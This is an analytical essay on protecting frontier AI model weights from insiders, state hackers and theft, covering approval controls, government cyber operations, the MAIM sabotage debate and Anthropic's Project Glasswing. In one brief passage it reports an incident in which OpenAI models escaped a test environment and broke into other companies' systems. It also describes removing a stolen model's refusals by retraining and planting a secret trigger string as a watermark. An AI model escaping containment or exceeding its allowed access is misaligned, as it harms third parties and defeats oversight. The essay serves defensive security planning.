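Critics have argued online that Anthropic's ASL-3 standard leaves out many of the people best placed to steal the weights, because it excludes "sophisticated insiders". One critic was most concerned about the cloud companies whose machines Anthropic rents. The critic estimated that hundreds of people had both opportunity and motive, but later said it might be only tens.

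An Anthropic employee replied that the standard covers people at partner companies who can touch the machines but are not authorised to access the weights, and that the company is well protected against them. The employee added that Anthropic would still treat a theft by someone the standard excludes as a security incident. The critic doubted that the protection would hold against a cloud provider's data centre managers and executives. The employee did not claim to know every detail of how Anthropic had checked its partners' controls.

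The dispute is partly about facts that neither side has published. The most important is how many people have authorised access, since each extra person adds to the risk.

The critic also suggested separating permission to use the weights from permission to copy them to a new machine or work on them without full logs. This would be a good amendment because many people need to run a model. A lab could then treat those who only run it as ordinary insiders, whom its defences should stop, and keep the exemption for the few who can copy the file.

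### Controls, and the cases they fit

| Control | Case where it would have helped | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Two-party approval for copying weights | None of the four | Nobody is known to have tried to copy weights |
| Compartments | Ding; perhaps Cathedral | Fewer files and systems within reach |
| Short-lived, narrow credentials | The contractors' API key | No access to Mythos Preview |
| Complete logs that someone reads | Ding | Discovery in weeks instead of 19 months |
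| Secured workspaces | The OpenAI recorder | A locked door, or an alarm when someone opened it |
| Vetting and outside-work checks | Ding; some contractors | Earlier warning of a second employer |
| Controls on cloud-provider staff | None of the four | Protection against a route that no known case has used |

Google already compartmented its files to some extent, restricting the most sensitive ones to staff whose duties related to them. But Ding, who wrote software for graphics chips, is also charged with taking designs for two generations of Google's own chips. A narrower compartment might have kept those designs from him, though it would not have protected the graphics-chip documents he needed for his work.

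A short-lived credential expires after, say, an hour, and the system issues a new one only after checking the person and device again, so a stolen credential soon stops working. Expiry alone might not have stopped the contractors, because the flaw stayed open for weeks and they could have collected a new key each time. A key that worked only for their assigned models would have kept them out of Mythos Preview however long it lasted.

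Tamper-evident logs make it hard for an insider to erase a trail unnoticed. Each entry includes a short fingerprint calculated from the entry before it, so if someone alters or deletes an old entry, the fingerprints no longer match. The lab also stores the newest fingerprint on a machine that the log's administrators can't change, because otherwise an administrator could recalculate the whole chain. The Volt Typhoon hackers deleted selected log entries, and a log of this kind would have shown the gap.

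For eleven months, the setting that turned off the biological filters on Anthropic's feedback platforms also turned off the record of what those filters would have caught. Anthropic had to review the transcripts afterward with another model, and found no clearly concerning misuse. A lab should therefore treat an unexpected lack of log entries as an alarm. In Ding's case, Google had recorded his uploads, but nobody looked at them until the company had another reason to suspect him.

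Secured workspaces are rooms where staff discuss or handle the most sensitive material. Only people on a list can open the door, phones stay outside, and security staff search the room for devices. A man allegedly entered an executive meeting room at OpenAI without permission, and a door that checked badges would have stopped him or recorded his name. Secured workspaces also shouldn't have televisions with open USB ports, which can hide and power a recorder.

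Vetting before hiring would have done little about Ding, who joined Google three years before the Rongshu offer. Regular checks on outside jobs might have done more, since he pitched his company to investors at a conference. Employers can't see private messages of the kind prosecutors describe in the OpenAI case, and it isn't a crime to discuss a job abroad. The obvious improvement for contractors is for labs to set the screening standard themselves and audit the vendors.

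A lab needs separate controls for its cloud provider's staff because it doesn't employ them. The lab can keep the weights encrypted even while the chips are using them, and hold the keys itself. It can also require its approval before the provider's administrators log in to its machines, ask for two technicians to be present whenever anyone opens a server, and receive its own copy of the logs. These controls depend on the provider's cooperation, so the lab has to write them into the contract before it moves its weights there.

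### How two-party approval changes a recruiter's task

Two-party approval would not have helped in any of the four cases, but it matters most against someone who does want the weights. In a strict version, an engineer who needs a copy files a request naming the destination and the reason. The system picks a second person from another team, who reads the request on their own device and approves it by touching a hardware key. The storage system checks both approvals and allows that one copy, for an hour. Changing the approval software also takes at least two people.

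Suppose 30 people can copy a lab's weights, and a foreign intelligence officer approaches them one by one to find someone who will. Each person has a 5 per cent chance of agreeing and a 10 per cent chance of reporting the approach. Otherwise, they refuse without reporting it. The officer has about a one in three chance of finding a willing person before anyone reports. If copying takes two people, the officer needs two to agree before anyone reports, and the chance falls to about 11 per cent. Collusion is harder still if the lab picks the second person at random for each request, because a request then has only a 1 in 29 chance of reaching the accomplice.

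Careless approval undoes much of this. If honest colleagues approve half of the requests they receive without checking them, the officer needs only one recruit and succeeds about 17 per cent of the time, which is better than trying to recruit two. The second person therefore needs time to check each request, and a lab should occasionally send a fake one to see whether anyone objects.

A recruit who can use a colleague's credentials to approve requests removes the benefit of a second approver and puts the officer's odds back at one in three. If approving only takes a click on a web page, the colleague's unlocked laptop is enough. A hardware key is harder to borrow, but a colleague might lend one as a favour, much as one scanned Ding's badge for him. An intruder who had stolen a signing key like the one Storm-0558 took from Microsoft might be able to forge both approvals without recruiting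 anyone.

### What the controls cost

The most common complaint is that such controls slow research. If 200 researchers each waited ten minutes for an approval twice a day, together they would lose about 67 hours a day, roughly the working time of eight people. A lab can avoid most of this by letting researchers run the model freely through software that can't export the weights, and requiring approval only when someone wants to copy them, which may happen a few times a week. Compartments slow research more, because they keep teams from combining ideas.

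Insider controls can also lead to suspicion of staff because of their nationality. When the jury convicted Ding, an FBI official said he had stolen "on behalf of China's government", but seven months later the judge found insufficient evidence for that. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports that in June the judge rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. Whatever the merits of that claim, Chinese-born engineers at other companies have reason to worry that an ordinary business interest in China will look like spying.

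Nationality has some relevance, because a government can put pressure on relatives who still live under its control, but it makes a poor filter. Suppose a lab has 3,000 employees, 600 of them from countries it worries about, and one in 1,000 of those 600 would steal for a state, compared with one in 4,000 of the others. The two groups would then contain the same expected number of thieves. Watching only the 600 would miss half of the expected thieves and place almost 600 innocent people under suspicion. State recruiters would also learn to approach employees outside the watched group.

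Approvals and logs that apply to everyone avoid this problem. The lab can also give staff a confidential way to report pressure without risking their jobs. In the example above, if the share of people who report an approach rose from 10 to 20 per cent, the officer's chance of finding one recruit would fall from a third to a fifth.

The third drawback is that rules against leaks can silence staff who have honest concerns. On 9 October, the day of Alfozan's arrest, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking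 out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with the evaluator METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules said. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can have a sound rule and enforce it more strictly against its critics.

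A lab can reduce the conflict by writing down in advance what staff may tell outside evaluators and through which channel. It can also give leak investigations and access to the logs to someone who does not report to the executives under criticism, so that monitoring meant to catch spies does not also show managers who has been talking to METR.

This affects security as well as fairness, because people often notice what automated monitoring misses. An outside tip exposed the contractors' API key, and OpenAI's staff found the recorder. Employees who expect trouble for raising concerns may also not report a suspicious colleague or an approach from a recruiter. If the share who would report an approach fell from 10 to 5 per cent, the officer in the example would find a willing insider about half the time.

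## Government operations and threats on a lab's behalf

Approvals, logs and locked rooms protect a lab only inside its own systems. Persistent engagement also means acting against hackers in the networks they operate from, which American law forbids a private company to do on its own. A lab can benefit from that part of the approach only if a government carries it out.

### Hunting on other countries' networks

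Cyber Command's policy of defending forward means disrupting hostile activity near its source. In its cooperative form, called hunting forward, a foreign government lets a Cyber Command team search its networks for intruders, and the team brings back what it learns about the intruders' tools.

General Joshua M. Rudd, the Command's new head and also director of the NSA, told the Senate in April that the Command carried out more than two dozen hunt-forward missions in 2025 (Rudd, 2026, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*). Its teams have deployed more than a hundred times in recent years, to over 30 countries. The Command often publishes the malware they find so that security companies everywhere can recognise it.

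These figures measure only effort, since two dozen missions could have stopped many intrusions or none. They also show that the Command has many demands on its force. It has to support operations against drug cartels and Iran, in Venezuela and across the Pacific, and a frontier lab would compete with these for help. Rudd called the force "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment".

### What this can do for a company's network

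The simplest help the government can give a lab is a warning. More than a hundred companies exchange information with the Command through a voluntary programme called UNDERADVISEMENT, which Rudd credits with helping network owners close weaknesses and remove intruders. A malware sample from an ally's network could help a lab in the same way, but not against hackers who install almost no malware, such as Volt Typhoon.

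A warning that a foreign government has ordered its hackers to target a lab's newest model would be especially useful to the lab, because only an intelligence service is likely to discover the order. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece from early 2025, proposed that American intelligence agencies look for such plans and share them in classified and unclassified briefings. Even a late warning could help. If a limit on outbound data makes copying the model's weights take months, a lab that hears of the plan in the third week can still stop the theft.

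The government can also disrupt the servers and hijacked routers that hackers work from. The FBI's action against Volt Typhoon showed that the hackers rebuild, so a lab mostly gains time. In the earlier example, an intruder had a 90 per cent chance of gaining a foothold in a given year. If the government stopped the hackers for three months of that year, and they didn't make up for the lost time, the chance would fall only to 82 per cent. Disruption would help more during a vulnerable period, such as the week when a lab moves its weights to a new data centre.

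The third option is to invite government hunters into the lab's network. Cyber Command can sign cooperative research agreements with companies, and Rudd says these let its operators work with local defenders who want to improve at detecting whether they have been compromised. Hunters who know how a particular state's hackers behave might recognise activity that the lab's staff would mistake for ordinary administration.

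Hunting for intruders inside the network would probably protect the weights more than disruption would. In the same invented example, the weights had a 34 per cent chance of being stolen over five years. Three months of disruption every year would lower that to 32 per cent, while hunters who halved the intruder's chance of reaching the weights would lower it to 19 per cent. Disruption helps less in this example because it affects only the intruder's foothold.

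A lab has reasons to hesitate before letting government hunters onto its network. Each hunter is another insider, so the lab should let them read its logs and search its office systems without giving them a way into the machines that hold the model weights. The general who would send them also commands people who break into foreign networks through undisclosed flaws. The NSA reported a Windows 10 flaw to Microsoft in 2020, but a lab can't know which flaws the agency is keeping for its own use.

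The lab is also likely to see some signs of an intrusion before the government does. Rudd says foreign hackers frequently work through American-owned networks without the owners' knowledge, and Microsoft alerted the NSA to the Chinese telecoms intrusions. A partnership with the government will therefore work better if the lab keeps good logs of its own.

### More attackers than the approach was built for

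In April 2026 Lieutenant General Lori Reynolds, a former head of the Marine Corps' cyber forces, told a conference that AI would probably strain persistent engagement, which the military had built around a few sophisticated adversaries. She called the approach "insufficient by itself", according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*. She still wanted the military to be constantly "sparring" as far from American territory as possible, but also to learn to "fight hurt", or keep working while damaged.

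A command that can contest a few dozen skilled groups cannot contest thousands of small ones, and AI agents now give small groups some of the skills that used to distinguish the few dozen. Cyber Command is adopting AI too, and 2026 is the first year it has had money specifically for that. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, told Axios that the Command is building systems that can switch between models from any vendor or country, but that it would never release a tool that acts without human oversight. AI should let the Command run more operations with the same staff, but it would still have to choose which opponents to contest.

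Cyber Command would presumably choose to act against the most capable state groups, which are also the ones a lab is least able to stop alone. A lab should therefore not count on it for protection from other attackers.

Government help for companies may also depend on which agency has which tools. In April the NSA had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, did not. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had complicated the government's access to its models, and a lab fighting one part of the government may find it harder to ask another for protection.

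### Bringing companies into cyber operations

The White House moved in 2026 to use private companies against foreign hackers. Its March cyber strategy promised to "unleash the private sector", as quoted in the law firm Paul, Weiss's summary, *White House Establishes Program to Allow Private Sector to Engage in Certain*. On 12 August President Trump signed *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum that creates a programme for vetted companies to spy on foreign criminal hackers and disrupt their systems.

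Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) describes the program as a change from a long-standing legal bar on companies "hacking back". The bar still applies to a company acting alone. A participating company signs a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security, and the departments may require it to put up a bond of at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks the contract. The company proposes each operation, and one official from each department must review it and approve it in writing. The officials may not approve any operation likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to count as a use of force under international law.

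The programme covers foreign criminal groups but excludes the attackers a frontier lab worries about most, those that are part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction. For example, a lab could not use it against the Russian intelligence officers behind the Midnight Blizzard intrusion.

However, the exclusion is narrower than it looks, because officials assume that a group is independent unless they have clear intelligence to the contrary, and a private contractor that hacks both for a government and for itself is not wholly under government direction. The definition might also cover some of the proxy services that resell access to American models, since Anthropic says they use stolen credit cards and login keys. A lab would not have to take part itself, because the memorandum allows other businesses to pass threat information to a participating company, which can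 then propose an operation.

CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* finds that the memorandum lacks details that will decide whether the programme works. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* notes that the memorandum does not rule out operations run by AI agents, and recommends testing the agents first, monitoring them in real time and giving operators a way to shut them down. It cites an incident last summer in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An agent that made a similar mistake during a real operation could hit a government's systems instead of a gang's.

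Labs have moved closer to the military. According to Just Security, the Pentagon reached agreements in May with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, to make their technology available on classified systems, and reports in June suggested that Anthropic was helping the NSA use Mythos for offensive operations. This work may bring a lab more protection, but it also gives a foreign government that already wanted to copy the lab's models for commercial reasons a military reason to copy or disable them.

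### Government help, and the duties that might come with it

Several groups want Washington to designate AI as critical infrastructure, a legal category for systems whose loss would debilitate the country's security, economy or health. *The Invisible Backbone*, an August 2026 paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that AI developers lack the coordination and threat-sharing arrangements that come with the category. A designation would let the government name a lead agency for the sector, decide which companies the sector includes and develop security standards for them. The group also wants Congress to authorize the executive branch to set minimum security requirements.

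The designation would mainly give labs a channel for help. Volt Typhoon got into water, energy, transport and communications companies even though their sectors already had the status. Minimum security requirements would do more to protect a lab, because they could make every competitor spend money that none wants to spend alone.

The Cipher Brief's proposals also include an information-sharing centre for AI companies and regular guidance from CISA, the NSA and the FBI on securing unreleased models. The agencies' advice so far has covered topics such as running other developers' AI systems and resisting distillation. Sella Nevo's plan would go much further, with government-run facilities and NSA attack exercises.

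Laws in force require less. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against theft and tampering, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 specifies a level on RAND's scale. A lab could comply with SB 53 while admitting that the defences it describes would not stop a state.

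Closer ties with the government might also deter some intruders. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* considers what happens when AI companies work inside the laboratories that look after American nuclear weapons. The US government might mistake a theft of commercial AI secrets there for spying on the nuclear arsenal and respond more harshly, so a foreign state has to weigh that risk. But such a mistake could also start a serious crisis, and hackers can go after the less secure universities and cloud services that share the data. An AI lab therefore can't rely on this deterrence and needs to guard the additional connections either way.

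### A strategy that depends on sabotage

All these measures assume that a government wants its labs to be hard to break into, but one widely discussed proposal depends on the labs staying vulnerable to other states.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might be able to dominate all the others. It therefore predicts that a great power would sabotage a rival's project before the project succeeded. If each side knows this, neither can expect to win by racing. The paper calls the resulting form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

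The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one. But a state practising MAIM threatens to wreck a project before it is finished, rather than to retaliate after an attack as a nuclear power does.

A state would start with mild measures and move up an escalation ladder. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) explains that each lower step gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether harsher measures are necessary.

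| Step | Example | What a lab's own security can do |
|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | Secretly corrupting a training run | A great deal, if it controls who can change code and data |
| Overt cyberattack | Malware that damages chips or cooling equipment | Something, though it can't protect a power company's network |
| Physical attack | Missiles or drones against a data centre | Almost nothing |
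| Wider hostilities | Attacks on targets unrelated to AI | Nothing |

Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible that a lab could keep a superpower from getting its weights, and they aim for security that stops terrorists and insiders. That is close to RAND's SL3 and roughly where the Financial Times' sources placed OpenAI and Anthropic in December. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), threats of sabotage work only if security is strong enough to keep models from non-state groups but weak enough for countries to see each other's progress and sabotage it.

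In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call security at most labs "remarkably lax". They advise states against hardening AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. They also argue that a lab would fall behind if it spent the time and effort needed to close all its security gaps soon.

### Would the threat hold?

Deterrence needs a line that both sides can recognise. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it at fully automated AI research, in which many AI systems design their successors without human researchers. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, reply that everyone can recognise a missile launch, but AI research becomes automated gradually. For example, in Anthropic's August test, its model scored partway to the level that would indicate it could replace research staff. A foreign government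 would have to decide which intermediate score justified an attack, probably without seeing the test.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line need not be precise. American generals have never specified exactly which cyberattacks on infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the power grid. They also expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. The power-grid example only partly supports them, because a national blackout is a single, obvious event. A government might well hesitate for a long time over a gradual change it can see only through spies.

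MIRI doubts that sabotage would do enough damage to deter a government. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they might notice interference and go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI's author took part in, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both continued more slowly. MIRI argues that the threat of a delay is unlikely to deter a government if the prize is world dominance.

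Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat is useful even if the rival keeps going, because the rival has to spend money on protection instead of research, may choose less dangerous methods, and reveals its intentions by refusing to negotiate. This is a reasonable case for imposing costs, but slowing down a determined competitor achieves less than deterring one.

A threat also has to be believable. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore prefer the risk of an American lead to the risk of nuclear war, and if Washington expects that, China's threat of sabotage won't deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja say sabotage can deter even when nobody knows who did it. This works better for a corrupted training run than for a missile strike, whose origin is hard to hide.

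Another objection comes from Iskander Rehman and his co-authors, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argue that a government loses its programme whether it stops to avoid sabotage or is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to escape sabotage. The objection is strongest if the attacker stays on the lower steps of the ladder. The higher steps threaten more than the programme, but they also bring a risk of war that makes the threat hard to believe.

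*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the threat works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that improvements in hardware and methods will probably make any such arrangement temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM may last only some years, until states can agree on a system of inspections. They think the threat of sabotage would make governments more willing to accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state needs good information about a rival's project to make a credible threat, and the threat is supposed to produce that information.

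MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the concentration of chips needed for frontier models, because outsiders can monitor large data centres more easily than research methods. Others would rely less on threats. Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to deter conflict by making the AI industry and its supporting systems more resilient, as they propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*.

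### Two views of a rival, and what each needs from a lab

Cyber persistence theory and MAIM both assume that rival states can reach each other's systems and have strong reasons to act. Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett, who developed cyber persistence theory, expect rivals to keep exploiting those systems regardless of threats, while MAIM, proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, depends on rivals holding back for fear of sabotage.

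The disagreement is smaller over the most severe actions. Persistence theorists accept that the threat of force deters attacks on the scale of armed conflict, which include MAIM's physical strikes. Covert sabotage falls below that threshold, where the theory predicts that a victim will repair the damage, carry on and sabotage its opponent in return. Something close to this happened in the war games MIRI describes. Fischerkeller and Harknett object to thresholds because opponents will operate just short of them, and Wildeford and Delaney make the same objection to red lines for AI research.

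Strong lab security helps if persistence theory is right, but under MAIM its effect is mixed. If a lab becomes immune to covert sabotage, a frightened rival loses its mildest option and may turn to a more violent one. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article says weight theft is arguably a maiming attack, since it narrows the gap between states.

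This argument for leaving the weights stealable is uncomfortable, and it has a practical weakness. A lab can't leave a flaw open only to China. MAIM depends on a gap between what criminals and states can do, so that a lab's security can stop criminals but not states, and AI agents are narrowing that gap. Security that stopped only criminals in 2025 may not stop them in 2027. A stolen model could also spread from the first thief to others, which would defeat the aim of keeping it from terrorists.

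MAIM requires rivals to know roughly how far a project has got and to be able to interrupt it, but not to be able to copy its weights. Hendrycks and Khoja favour inspections of data centres and checks on where chips are, and a lab could allow both while keeping its weights behind a hardware egress limit. Rivals could still interrupt the project, because its data centre would be a large building that depends on an outside power supply. A government that wants to reassure rivals about an American project can offer them access for inspections and chip checks openly and on its own terms.

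## The Llama leak and planning for a stolen or altered model

A lab can take every precaution, with or without government help, and still lose its weights. How well it copes then depends largely on what it prepared beforehand. The best-known leak of model weights is that of Meta's Llama in 2023.

### How Llama spread

Meta announced the Llama models (then spelled LLaMA) on 24 February 2023. The largest had 65 billion weights. Meta offered them to academics and other researchers and decided on each application individually. On 3 March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and the full model was soon available through several torrents, according to CyberScoop. Torrent users download pieces of a file from each other, so there is no central server for a company to shut down.

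Meta tried to get the copies and links it could find taken down. On 6 March it asked Hugging Face to remove copies, and the site complied. On 20 March Meta (2023) sent the code-sharing site GitHub a copyright complaint about a program that downloaded the weights. GitHub applied the complaint to the program and every copy other users had made, 403 projects in all.

The companies that received these requests complied, but no requests went to the thousands of strangers who had the file on their own computers. GitHub had removed only a tool for downloading the weights, and the torrents worked without it. In a letter published in June (U.S. Senate, 2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote that models like Llama, once public, "will always be available to bad actors". They asked Meta how it had vetted the researchers and what it had done to track the copies.

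The leak did little visible harm. The senators could point to people using Llama to write Tinder profiles, but not to a serious crime. In July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download. The leak is therefore strong evidence about whether a company can recall leaked weights, but very weak evidence about the damage a model with the hacking skills of 2026 could do.

A state that stole a model would keep its copy secret, so far fewer people could misuse it than could misuse Llama after the leak. But Meta learned of its leak from the internet within days, and a lab could expect no such warning of a theft by a state. The lab's plan therefore has to work even when the lab only suspects that its model was stolen.

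### Before anything goes missing

A lab first needs a list of the models that would be dangerous if stolen and every place it stores them. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, point out that leading models stay inside a company for months before release and that some may never be released. They report that in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models. A company with that many models can easily lose track of one. The list should include backups, compressed copies, versions saved partway through training, versions that don't refuse requests, and anything a cloud provider holds.

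For each model, the lab should record what a thief could do with it that they couldn't do with an open model, who would be hurt, and who could help. A model that open models have already matched should have the lowest priority.

The lab can then delete copies it doesn't need. If each copy independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of losing at least one would be 9.5 per cent with 20 copies and 1.5 per cent with three.

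Marking each copy of a model can help trace a leak. If Meta had given every approved researcher a slightly different set of weights, it might have been able to tell whose copy was posted on 4chan. A thief could erase such a mark by compressing or retraining the model. A lab could instead train each copy to give a particular odd answer to a secret string of characters, then try the string on any suspicious model the public can use.

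This would also help the lab tell theft from distillation, because a distilled model would give the odd answer only if the distiller had happened to send the secret string. However, further training might remove the behaviour, and the lab can't test a model that a state keeps to itself.

Finally, the lab needs someone on duty at all hours with the authority to cut the connection to the machines that hold the weights, without waiting for the chief executive. It also needs named contacts at the FBI, the NSA, its cloud provider and other labs, and a way to reach them that doesn't use its own email. Midnight Blizzard read the mailboxes of Microsoft's senior leaders, and an intruder with the same access at a lab could follow its response by reading its email.

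### When the lab only suspects a theft

A lab may notice signs of theft itself, such as unusual outgoing traffic, a gap in the logs, or someone opening a decoy file. It may also get a warning from an intelligence agency or a tip like the one that exposed the contractors' use of Anthropic's API key. Any one of these signs usually has an innocent explanation.

Suppose the chance of a theft in any month is half a per cent, and an alarm goes off in 80 per cent of months with a theft and 2 per cent of months without one. After an alarm, the chance that a theft has happened is about 17 per cent. If a second, unrelated alarm of the same quality also goes off, the chance rises to about 89 per cent. A lab that waits for certainty after the first alarm will usually be right, but about one time in six it will give a thief more time.

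The lab should therefore begin with steps it can reverse, such as stopping all traffic from the machines that hold the model's weights, saving the logs before they expire, and suspending the accounts involved. Suppose that a two-day stoppage costs $5 million and saves a model that cost $500 million to build. If the chance of theft is 17 per cent, the stoppage has an expected value of about $85 million. The lab would have a false alarm about once every four years, which it can afford.

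An egress limit makes it much more valuable to stop a theft early, because the thief may have only part of the file. Part of a model is worth far less than all of it, though a skilled thief could perhaps retrain the missing portion.

Sometimes the investigation will be inconclusive. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about its stolen signing key and could not confirm any of them. A lab should set a deadline in advance, say 30 days. If it can't rule out a theft by then, it should take the easier steps it would take after a confirmed theft, such as telling the government in confidence and starting to help defenders. It should also be careful about what it announces, because a mistake can stand for a long time, as when Microsoft left a mistaken explanation uncorrected for six months.

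### After the weights have gone

Removing the intruder still matters after a theft, because it protects the next model. The lab has to replace passwords, login keys and signing keys together, because an intruder who keeps one working login may be able to collect the new ones. It should also expect the intruder to try to return immediately. Storm-0558 began sending phishing emails almost as soon as Microsoft cancelled the key the group had been using.

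The theft also puts the lab's customers at risk. With a private copy, a thief can test inputs as often as they like, without appearing in any log, until they find ones that make the model misbehave. They can then use those inputs against the version customers use. A company whose AI assistant reads email from strangers would want to know about the theft, and the lab may have to retire the version customers use early.

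Other people who need a warning may never have used the model. If it is good at hacking, makers of widely used software and operators of hospitals and power grids need one. If it could help someone make a biological weapon, so do public health agencies and companies that make DNA to order. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, argues that nobody can practically prevent misuse by sophisticated users, so society has to manage the consequences. He bases this on open models that anyone can already download, but it applies at least as strongly to a stolen one.

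### What holds a thief back

A thief still needs computers that can run the stolen model. Rescorla notes that the least demanding models run on a laptop, while the most capable need specialised hardware. A leading AI chip has roughly 200 gigabytes of memory, so a thief would need about ten to hold a 2-terabyte model, which any state can obtain.

A shortage of chips would limit a thief who wants to serve millions of users or run thousands of AI researchers at once, but it would hardly limit hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest break-in on AISI's test network used about $50 of computing. Even at four times that price, $1 million would pay for 5,000 attempts. A chip shortage therefore protects a lab's commercial lead better than it protects the thief's victims. Delaney and Acharya worry that even the lead might not last if China stole a model that could automate research, because China can build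 power stations and infrastructure quickly.

A thief also needs engineers who can work out how to run the model, which is a small obstacle for a government. Stanford researchers turned the smallest Llama into a chatbot called Alpaca at modest cost, but a frontier model in 2026 is far larger and its software is more complicated.

A stolen model loses commercial value as open models catch up. Rescorla estimates that the best open models, which are Chinese, are six months to a year behind the leading American ones, though some recent ones are competitive on certain tasks. But the stolen model can still break into a particular program until someone fixes that program.

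Safeguards restrain a thief even less, because further training removes a model's refusals. The filters that check customers' requests usually run as separate programs on the lab's servers, so a thief who copies only the weights avoids them.

### Project Glasswing and the value of a head start

If a lab can't make a dangerous model harmless after it is stolen, it can try to make the targets less vulnerable beforehand. Anthropic did this on a large scale, but its reason was that it expected other companies to build models as good at hacking as its Claude Mythos Preview, and it wanted defenders to use such a model first.

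Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) began on 7 April with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They could use the model to search their own systems and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic said the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One was 27 years old and in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

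Flaws proved easier to find than to fix. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws in open-source software to the maintainers, who are often volunteers, and they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) put the total at over 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000.

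The security company VulnCheck thinks the results are poor. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares Anthropic's public records on two dates.

| | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Published in Anthropic's register | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

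The register showed 15 new fixes in eight weeks. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, maintainers then had reports of 4,866 confirmed flaws that the register did not show as fixed. At 15 fixes every eight weeks, repairing them would take about 50 years. The maintainer of curl, a program many products use to transfer data, examined 34 reports and found that 19 did not describe a security flaw.

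However, Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the register leaves out a great deal, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own software without appearing in it. Outsiders can therefore measure only the open-source part. Anthropic said in May that customers using a related tool on their own code had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Paid staff who control a program can evidently repair it much faster than volunteers.

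VulnCheck also notes that hackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it traces to Anthropic, and doubts that the rest are useful to attackers. The low count doesn't show this, because one would also expect few attacks if defenders found the flaws first.

Glasswing suggests that a lab planning for theft should spend money on people to check and repair software flaws. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, but the shortage was of people to do this work. A lab that waited until after a theft to recruit them would lose weeks. It would do better to run each new model against the most important software before using the model widely, and to pay for the repairs.

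Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in June, and in October the company moved members into a permanent programme with three levels of access. By December, OpenAI's models could break into AISI's hardest test network, so the defenders' head start lasted eight months at most. A state that stole Mythos Preview in April would have had the same model as the defenders from the start.

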